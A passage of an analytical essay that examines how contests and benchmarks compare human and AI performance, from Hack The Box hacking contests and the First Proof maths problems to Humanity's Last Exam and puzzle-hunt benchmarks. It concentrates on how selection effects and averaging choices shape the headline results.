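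The company's claim that creative work remains a human stronghold has a similar problem. It cites "near-parity" among elite teams in coding and in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), where the ratios were 2.09 and 2.17. Those ratios aren't near parity, and both are higher than the 1.69 the company gives for elite teams overall. If they describe elite teams, the AI advantage was larger than usual in the two supposedly creative areas. Across all teams, the lowest ratio was 1.68, in forensics, and the highest was 5.15, in secure coding.

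The AI teams were also faster. Among teams that solved a given challenge, AI teams were 1.4 times as fast at the median, 2.9 times as fast in the top 10%, and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%. The weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower, however, and often got stuck in unproductive loops, according to the March 2026 press release from Hack The Box. The company does not explain when the clock starts. If it starts when the contest opens, the comparison has the same flaw as the time totals at the programming final, since agents can work on many challenges at once. Agents also don't need to sleep during a 72-hour contest.

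### Where 3.2 and "27% against 16%" come from

Hack The Box also reports a solve rate of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams. The ratio is 1.7, about half the 3.2 in its other headline figure, because the two figures cover different teams and average them differently.

The 3.2 is a mean of ratios. If *a* is the share of AI teams that solved a challenge and *h* the share of human-only teams, the calculation over the 36 challenges is

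(*a*₁/*h*₁ + *a*₂/*h*₂ + … + *a*₃₆/*h*₃₆) / 36.

Each challenge counts equally, however few teams solved it. The company chose this method to keep the most popular challenges from dominating the result, which is reasonable, but it gives a lot of influence to challenges that almost nobody solved. If 50% of AI teams and 25% of human teams solve one challenge, and 6% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 6, and their mean is 4. The ratio of the average solve rates, 28% and 13%, is only about 2.2.

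Rarely solved challenges also make the result unstable. If five of the 958 human teams solve a challenge, each extra AI team that solves it raises the ratio for that challenge by 1.6.

The 27% and 16% are means over only the teams that solved at least one challenge, which excludes 54% of the human-only teams and about 28% of the AI teams. (Hack The Box says that 73.3% of AI teams solved something, but its count of 87 out of 120 is 72.5%.) Leaving out the teams that scored zero therefore raises the human average more than the AI average.

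The 441 human teams that solved at least one challenge solved 16% of the challenges on average. Including the teams that solved none lowers the average to about 7% across all 958 human teams. For the AI teams, the same change lowers the average from 27% across 87 teams to about 20% across all 120.

| Teams included | Method | AI teams | Human-only teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one solve | Ratio of averages | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
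| At least one attempt | Ratio of averages | about 20% | about 7% | about 2.7 |
| At least one attempt | Mean of ratios | | | 3.2 |

Most of the difference between the two headlines comes from the teams that solved nothing. Whether to include them depends on why they solved nothing. A human team that looked at one challenge on the first evening and then quit is little evidence about human ability, but a team that worked for three days without solving anything did fail, as did an AI agent that couldn't get started. Hack The Box doesn't separate these cases, so the fairest summary may be that the typical AI team solved between 1.7 and 2.7 times as many challenges as the typical human team.

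The press release compares the 27% with 16% for "top human-only teams". But the company's report gives these figures for teams that solved at least one challenge, nearly half of the human field. The ratio of 27 to 16 also happens to match the 1.69 for the top 5%, so the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

### Whether the best humans really won

The best human-only team beat the best AI team 36–32, but this is weak evidence that the best people are better than the best AI teams, because the human field was eight times larger.

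If AI agents made no difference, each of the 1,078 teams would be equally likely to come first, and a human-only team would win 89% of the time. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of the 958 human-only teams would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, and the best of the 120 teams with AI agents about 2.6. The larger number of human-only teams would therefore put their best team about 0.6 standard deviations ahead on average.

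The typical AI team did better than the typical human team, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. This estimate is based on solve rates and assumes that ability follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, and that a team solves a challenge if its ability is above some threshold. On average, 19.1% of human teams solved a very easy challenge, which puts the threshold 0.87 standard deviations above the human mean. For AI teams the figure was 42.6%, which puts the same threshold 0.19 standard deviations above the AI mean. The easy challenges, with solve rates of 5.9% for human teams and 20.1% for AI teams, give almost the same gap.

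Adding 0.7 to 2.6 gives 3.3 for the best AI team, compared with 3.2 for the best human team. The best result in a field of this size typically varies by about 0.4 standard deviations from one contest to the next, so on these assumptions the top AI and human teams should have been about level, with luck deciding the winner.

The bell curve is a rough assumption. A public contest may attract many casual entrants and a few professional teams, in which case the number of professionals matters more than the total. The teams also chose their own side. Some of the strongest security experts may have preferred to work without AI, while some AI teams may have been developers who wanted to test an agent and knew little about security. Hack The Box does not explain how it kept AI tools out of the human-only teams. The company could run a better test with the data it already has by drawing 120 human-only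 teams at random many times and averaging the top score from each draw.

The three challenges that no AI team solved are open to the same objection. Suppose any team, with or without AI, has a 0.3% chance of solving a particular challenge. By the formula from the last section, there is a 94% chance that at least one of 958 teams will solve it, but only a 30% chance that at least one of 120 will. Even if AI teams were three times as likely to succeed, all 120 would fail about a third of the time, so three such failures out of 36 challenges would not be surprising. The failures might still reflect a real weakness, which could be tested by giving the same three challenges to many more AI teams.

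The AI side also included people, so the result compares people working without AI to people working with it. The human-only team beat the best of 120 pairings of people and agents in November 2025, which solved 32 of the 36 challenges. A stronger expert directing the same agents might have solved all 36. An AI system working alone might have solved fewer than 32, or more if its operators were slowing it down.

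Hack The Box, which published the report, also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells cybersecurity training to more than 800 companies, and in the report it advises security managers to budget for training, keep their best people and teach staff to direct AI agents. A finding that AI helps most teams but top experts still win suits that business. The solve counts are probably accurate, because software checked the flags. The claims about a "creativity moat" and a ceiling on AI are more doubtful, since the company's own ratios only weakly support them.

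### The 2026 event measured something else

The 36–32 result is from NeuroGrid in November 2025, and Help Net Security's August 2026 article dates it correctly, but only further down. The article is headlined *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* and opens with the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another contest run by Hack The Box. A reader who stopped there would think that the human team won in 2026.

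Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the company brief behind the article, lists the two contests as separate events and attributes the 36 and the 32 to NeuroGrid. The 2026 contest, also known as Project Nightfall, was for corporate security teams, and any team could register agent accounts alongside its human members. It had no separate AI and human sides. Fifty-four teams registered 93 agent accounts, and 46 of these were active. Agents made up 2.7% of all accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points.

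Agent accounts were most common among the leaders, appearing in 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) but only 16 of the next 75 (21%). Hack The Box cautions that this doesn't prove that agents caused the better results. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The agent accounts' small share of points is also a poor measure of how much AI contributed, because a team member can consult a model and then submit the flag from a human account.

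Fifteen teams completed every challenge in 2026, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. Half of all solves came within the first 13.8 hours of the contest, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. The company suspects that AI explains part of the speedup, along with better preparation and reusable tools, but the challenges and competitors also changed from year to year. Because 15 teams solved everything, the number of challenges solved no longer distinguished the best teams, and the contest did not measure how they would have done without AI.

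## Problems chosen because people had solved them or AI had failed them

Some well-known comparisons include problems because someone has already solved them or because AI models have already failed them, which can decide the winner in advance. The organisers of the programming final and of NeuroGrid, by contrast, could not know beforehand which teams would solve their problems.

Suppose a mathematician and an AI system can each solve 30 out of 100 problems, and their successes overlap only by chance, so there are nine problems both can solve. Their scores on a test drawn from the 100 depend entirely on how the organisers pick the problems.

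| Problems in the test | Number | Mathematician | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| Those the mathematician can solve | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| Those the AI system can solve | 30 | 30% | 100% |
| Those the AI system fails | 70 | 30% | 0% |
| Those the mathematician can solve and the AI system fails | 21 | 100% | 0% |

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses problems that people have solved. Husain's headline about humans winning the world's hardest maths test refers to this project. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions, includes only those that leading AI models had got wrong.

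### The second batch of First Proof

First Proof published the results of its second batch of problems on 10 June 2026. From March to May, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) asked mathematicians in many fields for problems from their own research. Each contributor needed a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. Contributors also wrote in advance about how hard their problem was, and another expert checked the human proof.

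In late April the contributors tried their problems on several AI models, including ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final test. The organisers dropped two other candidates, one because a model had reduced it directly to a published result and the other because a model had found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

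The organisers then ran four AI systems on their own rented servers, so nobody could steer a system towards an answer. Each system received all ten problems at once, could fetch papers from the internet, and had 24 hours to return ten written proofs. Only publicly available models could take part, alone or inside a harness whose code the organisers could publish. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that this rule excluded Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The scores therefore show what a mathematician could have bought in May 2026, and AI companies may already have had better systems internally.

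Thirty expert referees marked the solutions, with two or three reading each one. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Referees could rate a solution essentially flawless or recommend minor revisions, major revisions or rejection, and the top two grades counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without a second check. A correct proof passed even if its citations were terrible.

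| System | Main model | Problems solved, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |
| All four pooled | | 7 | about $9,100 |

ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and solved one more problem. Castelvecchi ranks UCLA second and OpenAI third, but each solved five problems, and OpenAI's entry earned two top grades to UCLA's one. Princeton's score is probably too low, because Princeton's developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four model calls.

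Some reports give the best score, ProofCouncil's, as "six" and others as "six or seven". ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness stopped trying. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro earned a top grade on that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others, so Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, instead attributes the "six or seven" to answers on the edge between minor and major revisions, but the published verdicts don't support this for ProofCouncil. On the problems it failed, the referees' doubts were between major revisions and rejection, neither of which is a pass. First Proof (2026) announced in October that ProofCouncil's nine correct answers in the next batch were two more than in this one,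 so the organisers now seem to accept the seventh.

### How the systems failed

No system solved Problems 4, 8 or 10. Johannes Schmitt, who worked on ProofCouncil, told Castelvecchi that in some cases the systems seemed to lack one unexpected idea, and in others they had the right plan but could not work out the details.

Problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, was the clearest case of a missing idea. ProofCouncil went beyond the published literature and marked its proof as incomplete, but it never found the most original step in the human proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth of MIT, who contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the one ChatGPT cited was almost the same as the result it had to prove.

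ProofCouncil's approach to Problem 10, in operator algebras, was correct, but one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair the write-up. On Problem 8, the system relied on a statement that it claimed was in the literature. The referees think the statement is probably true, but nobody had proved it, and a proof would take substantial work.

The referees often noticed that the systems proved routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, so the steps most likely to contain errors had the least support. Some errors were also hard to spot. On Problem 5, about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a result that holds "almost everywhere" (outside a negligible set of exceptions) as though it held everywhere. The organisers think a non-expert would struggle to find that mistake.

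Three systems solved Problem 2, on the shortest possible paper Möbius band, by adapting a published proof of a similar result by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels T, B, D and H, and did not cite it. Its solution passed because the proof was correct, though the organisers write that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a plagiarism charge.

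ProofCouncil also produced some original work. Its solution to Problem 5 took a different route from the human solution, proved a stronger intermediate result, and received the top grade from all three referees.

### The built-in ten out of ten

The selection rule guaranteed the human side ten out of ten, so an AI system could at best tie. No mathematician or team attempted all ten problems in 24 hours. Even so, Castelvecchi writes that the models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians", and The Aperiodical (2026), a mathematics news site, summarised the outcome as AI making some progress while humans solved all the problems.

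Several contributors estimated how long their own problem had taken them.

| Problem | Time the contributors needed | AI systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random processes | 4–5 weeks, three people | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4–5 months, two people | 2 of the 3 that submitted |
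| 7, combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours | 4 of 4 |

Only the contributors of Problem 7 clearly finished within a day. If the contributors had swapped problems and worked to the AI systems' deadline, most would have had too little time in an unfamiliar field, and their scores might have been very low.

The time people spent on a problem is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI systems. Guth's two weeks come to about 27 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, and every system failed to solve his problem. Two systems solved Problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months of serious effort. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder, but she thought they tended to be further from anything in the published literature.

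Even the count of ten human solutions is slightly generous, because the human answer to Problem 3 was partial. The problem asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors proved it for *p* up to 10^−46, and suspect that settling the whole range up to 1/3 may be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for other values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it can fail everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2. This AI answer was also partial, but the human one counted as a solution from the start.

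The test gives good evidence about how much unpublished research a public AI system could reproduce in a day without help. Contributors had kept their proofs offline, so the systems can't have memorised the answers, although related published proofs clearly helped. Between them, the four systems proved seven results that working mathematicians had needed for their own research. Ten problems are too few to measure the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of similar problems, a score of six out of ten would be compatible with a long-run success rate of about 26% to 88%.

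The preliminary AI tests had little effect on the score. If the organisers had kept the two problems they dropped and the systems had solved both, the pooled result would have been nine out of 12, or 75% instead of 70%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) goes too far in claiming that no frontier model could solve the First Proof problems when they came out. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems in the second batch. The organisers had not tested it on that batch beforehand because they could not use it under the data-protection terms they wanted.

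These problems cover only one part of a mathematician's job. The contributors had already found a question worth asking and stated it precisely, and they knew a short proof existed. The organisers write that they don't yet have a way to test whether AI systems can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### The first and third batches

First Proof's trial run in February 2026 had far fewer controls. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions online with encrypted answers and let anyone work on them for about a week. The human proofs were roughly five pages or shorter. There was no formal marking, and the organisers said the set was not yet a benchmark. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check,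 and it was often unclear how much people had helped.

OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it estimated that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct, after withdrawing an earlier claim about a sixth. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. These five proofs from February are therefore not comparable with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five in June, when the system had one try and no help.

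OpenAI also suggested that an academic department with the right specialists "could conceivably solve many of the problems in one week". That may be the most relevant human baseline anyone has proposed for First Proof, but it is a guess, and it gives the humans seven times as long as the AI systems had in June and perhaps dozens of people.

In the third batch, published on 14 October 2026, five AI systems attempted ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Each system again had 24 hours and no human help. Scores now ranged from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Wrong proofs could now lose points, while blank answers scored zero.

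ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra, running without an elaborate harness, solved seven. MerLean, another harness built on OpenAI models, solved four. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five others. Humanize, the only entry built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved none. Between them, the entries solved all ten problems, matching the perfect score that humans had by design, four months after the "humans outperform AI" headline.

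*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed. The cost of OpenAI's entry fell from $117 in June to $36 in October. Citations improved, but the referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027.

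### Problems that nobody had solved

For open problems, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős, the selection effect favours AI because any problem that mathematicians solved last year is no longer on the list.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is a better measure than a list of successes, but it is approximate because one group can cover several problems and some results are partial.

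One claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the important zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. The new paper claims a weaker result, that a strip of the region where these zeros could lie contains none. Roberts reports in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

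The work has been checked to varying degrees. OpenAI had many of the proofs formalised in Lean, which is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and that the result is new. *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that outside experts had not reviewed all of the work when it came out. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, had already been withdrawn.

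There is also some doubt about how the model produced the results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. His objection concerns the model's independence, not the correctness of the proofs. For its September claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. Mathematicians criticised how the company had handled verification and credit.

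Other evidence is weaker. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solve rate on *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, but AI models marked the answers and may share the same mistakes. In November, the LuminaBench project announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved 15 open problems in three days, with proofs checked in Lean (Radar Digital, *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days*, 2026). That is the project's own claim, and an open problem may be one that few people have tried.

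A verified solution to a problem that specialists have worked on for decades is better evidence of ability than a win in a timed contest, because people had much more time to solve the problem. But it can't show whether people or AI systems would solve more of the questions that come up in an ordinary year of research.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, on topics from Biblical Hebrew to hummingbird tendons. Riemer and Peter (2026) explain in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* that the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, and OpenAI's o1 8%.

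This kind of filtering lowers a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model always answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, always fails another 40, and gets each of the remaining 20 right a quarter of the time. It scores 45% on the full set. If the organisers test it once on each question and drop the ones it gets right, they keep the 40 it always fails and about 15 of the uncertain ones. On a second attempt, the model gets a quarter of those 15 right, or about 7% of the 55 questions left. Another model that is equally good but has unrelated gaps in its knowledge would still score about 45% on those 55.

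By January 2026 the top score was 38.3%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and GPT-5 was next with 25.3%. Some of the rise from o1's 8% may have come from newer models failing on different questions from the models used to filter the questions. But real models' failures overlap a lot, and the newer models were also much better. The 38.3% is probably out of date, since the best score on FrontierMath roughly tripled between October 2025 and June 2026.

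Riemer and Peter give scores only for AI models, so a low score does not show that people would do better. Each contributor presumably knew the answer to their own question, so their pooled score would be close to 100% by construction, like the human score in First Proof. But a typical physics professor who took the whole exam alone would probably fail nearly all the questions on ancient languages and anatomy. A useful human baseline would need a team of specialists who had not written the questions, working to a fixed time limit.

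### Choosing problems before anyone knows the answer

A fair comparison would use problems that nobody had solved, or tried on an AI model, when the organisers chose them. Mathematicians could register each question on the day they start work on it, and the organisers could draw 40 at random from the register. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) partly meets this standard by testing language models on randomly sampled conjectures, which prevents a company from showing only its successes. But researchers often publish a statement as a conjecture because they could not prove it, so the sample is still biased against people.

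The organisers would then give the 40 problems to human teams and AI systems with the same deadline and budget. Nobody could be on a team that attempted a problem they had registered. Referees would mark every proof without knowing where it came from, and both sides would lose points for wrong proofs. Hiding the source would be difficult because AI writing is easy to recognise. One First Proof referee called the phrase "it structurally mandates" especially egregious. An editor might have to rewrite all the proofs in a common style without changing the mathematics.

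Only the problems that exactly one side solved would help show which side is better. Suppose there were ten of these. If the sides were equally good, each problem would be like a coin toss, and the AI side would have a 17% chance of solving at least seven and about a 1% chance of solving at least nine. So a 7–3 result in its favor would be weak evidence that it is better, while 9–1 would be fairly convincing.

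Human work would cost more than running the AI systems. The contributor of Problem 10 in First Proof's second batch expected a strong graduate student in the field to need two or three weeks to solve it and write it up. At that rate, one person would need about 100 weeks to attempt 40 problems once. GPT-6 Astra's attempt at ten problems cost $36.

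## Tasks whose rules or method are not given

The programming finalists and the AI systems in First Proof had hard problems, but they knew what they had to produce. A puzzle hunt is a contest in which teams solve a series of puzzles with few or no instructions, so they have to work out for themselves what to produce. The answer to each puzzle is usually a word or short phrase.

### How a puzzle hides its method

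Suppose a page is titled "Uninvited Guest at the Picnic" and lists "2 cake, 6 pudding, 5 shortening". The list looks like a recipe. A solver might add up the numbers or search for a dessert that contains all three items. Neither approach leads to the answer, but nothing on the page rules either out.

The solver has to use each number to count letters. The second letter of "cake" is A, the sixth letter of "pudding" is N, and the fifth letter of "shortening" is T. The answer is ANT, and the title confirms it, because ants come to picnics without an invitation. The counting is easy, but thinking of the method is hard, and the solver gets no confirmation until the end.

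The list, though not its title, comes from the instructions given to AI models in *PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where it is an example of a common trick. Most real puzzles need several such discoveries in a row. The solutions in PuzzleWorld have 5.4 steps on average, and a few have as many as 30.

### PuzzleWorld

PuzzleWorld contains 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly event whose organisers design the puzzles for groups. Li and colleagues gave them to nine AI models and compared the results with those of two groups of nine people of high-school and college age. The novices had never done a puzzle hunt, while the enthusiasts had shown an interest in hunts or had been to one or two.

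| Solvers | Puzzles attempted | Correct answers | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, working alone | 36 attempts | 13.9% | 23.1% |
| Enthusiasts, working alone | 36 attempts | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 667 | 14.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the best model | 667 | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| Expert teams | none | 100%, assumed | 100%, assumed |

Each person tried four puzzles from a sample of about 33, with an hour for each. In total, the novices solved five puzzles and the enthusiasts solved 16. With so few attempts, the novices' long-run success rate could be from about 6% to 29%, and the enthusiasts' from about 30% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, did about as well as the novices and clearly worse than the enthusiasts, although it was tested on the whole collection and the people only on the sample.

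Li and colleagues wrote out each solution as a sequence of steps and measured how far each solver got. Gemini got much further than the novices, even though it finished about as few puzzles. On the puzzles they failed, Gemini got about 27% of the way, the novices 11% and the enthusiasts 13%, calculated from the table by counting each solved puzzle as 100%. People who found the way into a puzzle seem to have usually finished it, whereas Gemini more often made a good start and then went wrong. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because GPT-4o judged the steps from written explanations, and a person who is stuck may write less than a model does.

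The puzzles are designed for groups, but no human team took part. The 100% for expert teams is an assumption based on records from Puzzled Pint events in Syracuse and Bangalore, where the top teams consistently solved all five puzzles within two hours. The solo results allow a rough estimate of what a team could do. By Lorge and Solomon's formula, at least one of four enthusiasts working separately would solve a given puzzle 90% of the time, and at least one of four novices 45% of the time. The true figures would be lower because solvers often succeed on the same problems, as they did in the FrontierMath competition. Even so, a team of novices would probably have beaten Gemini 3 Pro.

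Li and colleagues analysed errors only for o3, an older model. In one puzzle, musical notes encoded binary numbers, Morse code and flag signals on different lines. The model identified the Morse code, then decoded every line as Morse code even though the result was nonsense.

o3 completed no steps on most puzzles but still averaged 40%, so it must have completed at least 70% of the steps, on average, in the puzzles it started correctly but did not finish. It therefore tended to fail either at the beginning or near the end. Many of the late failures may have come from steps that people do with a pencil. Li and colleagues examined 30 failed puzzles by hand and found that in 16, o3 failed at a step that needed sketching or spatial reasoning, such as tracing a path through a grid.

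Puzzled Pint publishes its puzzles and solutions, some of which have been online since 2010, so the models may have seen them in training. To check this, Li and colleagues asked o3 to reproduce the introductory text of 40 puzzles it had solved, and it could not do so for any of them. This is only weak evidence that o3 had not seen the puzzles, because a model could remember an answer without remembering the introduction.

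### EnigmaEval

Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* has 1,161 puzzles from eight sources, including Puzzled Pint and the much harder MIT Mystery Hunt. Its normal set ranges from beginner-friendly events to advanced competitions. Puzzles in its hard set need five or more complex steps, give solvers little chance to confirm they are on the right track, and disguise the intermediate answers.

In late October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 39.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36.8%. The margin of error is almost three points either way, so the three are effectively tied. These scores combine the normal and hard puzzles. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, reported in July that frontier models still scored near zero on the hard set. If a fifth of the puzzles were hard and Claude Fable 5 solved none of those, it would have solved about half of the normal ones.

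Contamination could have raised these scores. Scale Labs tested most of the models after releasing the benchmark, and marks their results with a warning. Organisers of several source events had also put their puzzles in public archives long before that. Anyone has been able to download the whole collection since July 2026, so the problem will be worse for future models. Scale Labs gives no human score.

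### Puzzling-Bench

The newest of the three collections comes from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles for others to solve and mark the right answer when someone finds it. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathered 23,777 of these puzzles and tested nine models on 255 that need no pictures. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%.

At least one model solved 176 (91%) of the 193 puzzles on which no model timed out or hit a technical error. The models often failed on the same puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the time when GPT-6.1 Sol failed, compared with 28% overall.

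The 17 unsolved puzzles show which hidden methods the models still fail to find. Ordinary riddles made up 75 of the 193 puzzles but only three of the 17. The models did worse on puzzles that hide a message in how the text is presented, such as in its layout. Five of the 17 involve mathematics.

Hints had a large effect on the models' scores. Of the 255 puzzles, 40 had at least one hint from the person who posted them. When Sharma and colleagues removed the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on those puzzles fell by about 10 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15. Both models lost around 25 points on puzzles with two or more hints, but there were fewer than 20 of these, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The result suggests that the models could often carry out a solution once someone had pointed them towards the method.

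The human score is 100% because Sharma and colleagues excluded the roughly 4,000 questions, 13% of the site's total, that had no accepted answer. Nearly 98,000 people have posted on the site, and they could take days over a puzzle. A single visitor would solve far fewer puzzles.

The site is public, so here too the puzzles may have been in the model's training data. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 77% of the puzzles posted up to 2020 and 67% of those posted from May 2026 onwards, after its training data ended. The test included only 56 recent puzzles, so the drop could be due to chance. Recent puzzles may also be harder.

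### Why these scores don't share a scale

| | PuzzleWorld | EnigmaEval | Puzzling-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles tested | 667 | 1,161 | 255 |
| Pictures | yes | yes | no |
| Marking of answers | AI judge | exact match | exact match, then AI judge |
| Human score | 36 solo attempts per group | none | 100% by construction |
| Best model | Gemini 3 Pro, 18% | Claude Fable 5, 39% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 75% |

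It is tempting to read 18%, 39% and 75% as progress over a year, and better models surely explain some of the rise. But two models took both of the last two tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37% on EnigmaEval and 60% on Puzzling-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24% and 63%. A change of test therefore added 23 points for one model and 39 for the other. It also changed their order, since GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead on EnigmaEval and slightly behind on Puzzling-Bench. (The models ran with different reasoning settings in the two tests, which may account for part of this.)

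Scores also depend on how answers are marked. Exact matching accepts an answer only if it agrees with the key after a program has standardized details such as capitalization. A riddle's answer can take many forms, so exact matching alone would have given GPT-6.1 Sol 43% on Puzzling-Bench. The AI judge raised that to 75%. The judge appears reliable, since replacing it with either of two others changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points. Exact matching probably lowers scores less on EnigmaEval, where most answers are single words or short phrases.

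People could still be ahead on hard puzzles, but none of the three benchmarks compared human teams and current models on the same puzzles.

### The MIT Mystery Hunt

The MIT Mystery Hunt would be a good place to hold a contest between human teams and AI systems. Every January, teams work through a weekend to find a coin hidden on campus. According to The Tech's *The Providence Bureau of Invest-Egg-Ations wins the 2026 MIT Mystery Hunt* (2026), more than 5,000 people in about 280 teams took part that year. The winning team needed about 50 hours to solve roughly 230 puzzles, and 15 teams finished.

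Neither The Tech nor Irpan's (2026) long account of competing in the hunt mentions an AI-only entrant. Irpan's team of 32 experienced solvers finished eleventh. He writes that they used language models "a bit", mostly after a Google search had failed, and that the effect on their speed was small but not zero. Once, Gemini 3 identified what a chart referred to, which helped the team with two other parts of the same puzzle. Irpan would prefer organisers to ban language models from puzzle hunts, so the 2026 hunt evidently had no ban.

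After the hunt, people tried a few of the text-only puzzles on GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved two, in 41 and 16 minutes. Irpan's team had got stuck on one of these because they missed a single step in the middle, and eventually found the answer by working backwards from other parts of the hunt. Both puzzles were close to mathematics and coding, and on one the model started with five letters it had been given. Two puzzles out of 230 are weak evidence of how an AI system would do over the whole weekend, but GPT-5.2 Pro is now several generations old.

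Irpan also describes how a strong team went wrong. Late in the hunt, the team had to combine the answers to 26 earlier puzzles, one for each letter of the alphabet. They noticed that the order they had worked out for the letters, read as a code, formed a single closed loop. A random order does this only once in 26 times, so they took the loop for a clue and built theories on it until the organisers told them to ignore it. This is much the same mistake that o3 made with the Morse code.

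On another puzzle, Irpan became convinced that his approach was right and got stuck, and so did the person he asked to check his data. People who had not worked on it solved it the next afternoon. A single model that keeps adding to its own reasoning gets no fresh look, but a harness could provide one by starting several attempts from scratch. Irpan also thinks that hints from the organisers, who became more generous once the winners had found the coin, saved his team about eight hours.

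### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Each player works alone and needs none of the cultural knowledge that puzzle hunts require. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to test how well people and AI systems adapt to something new (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

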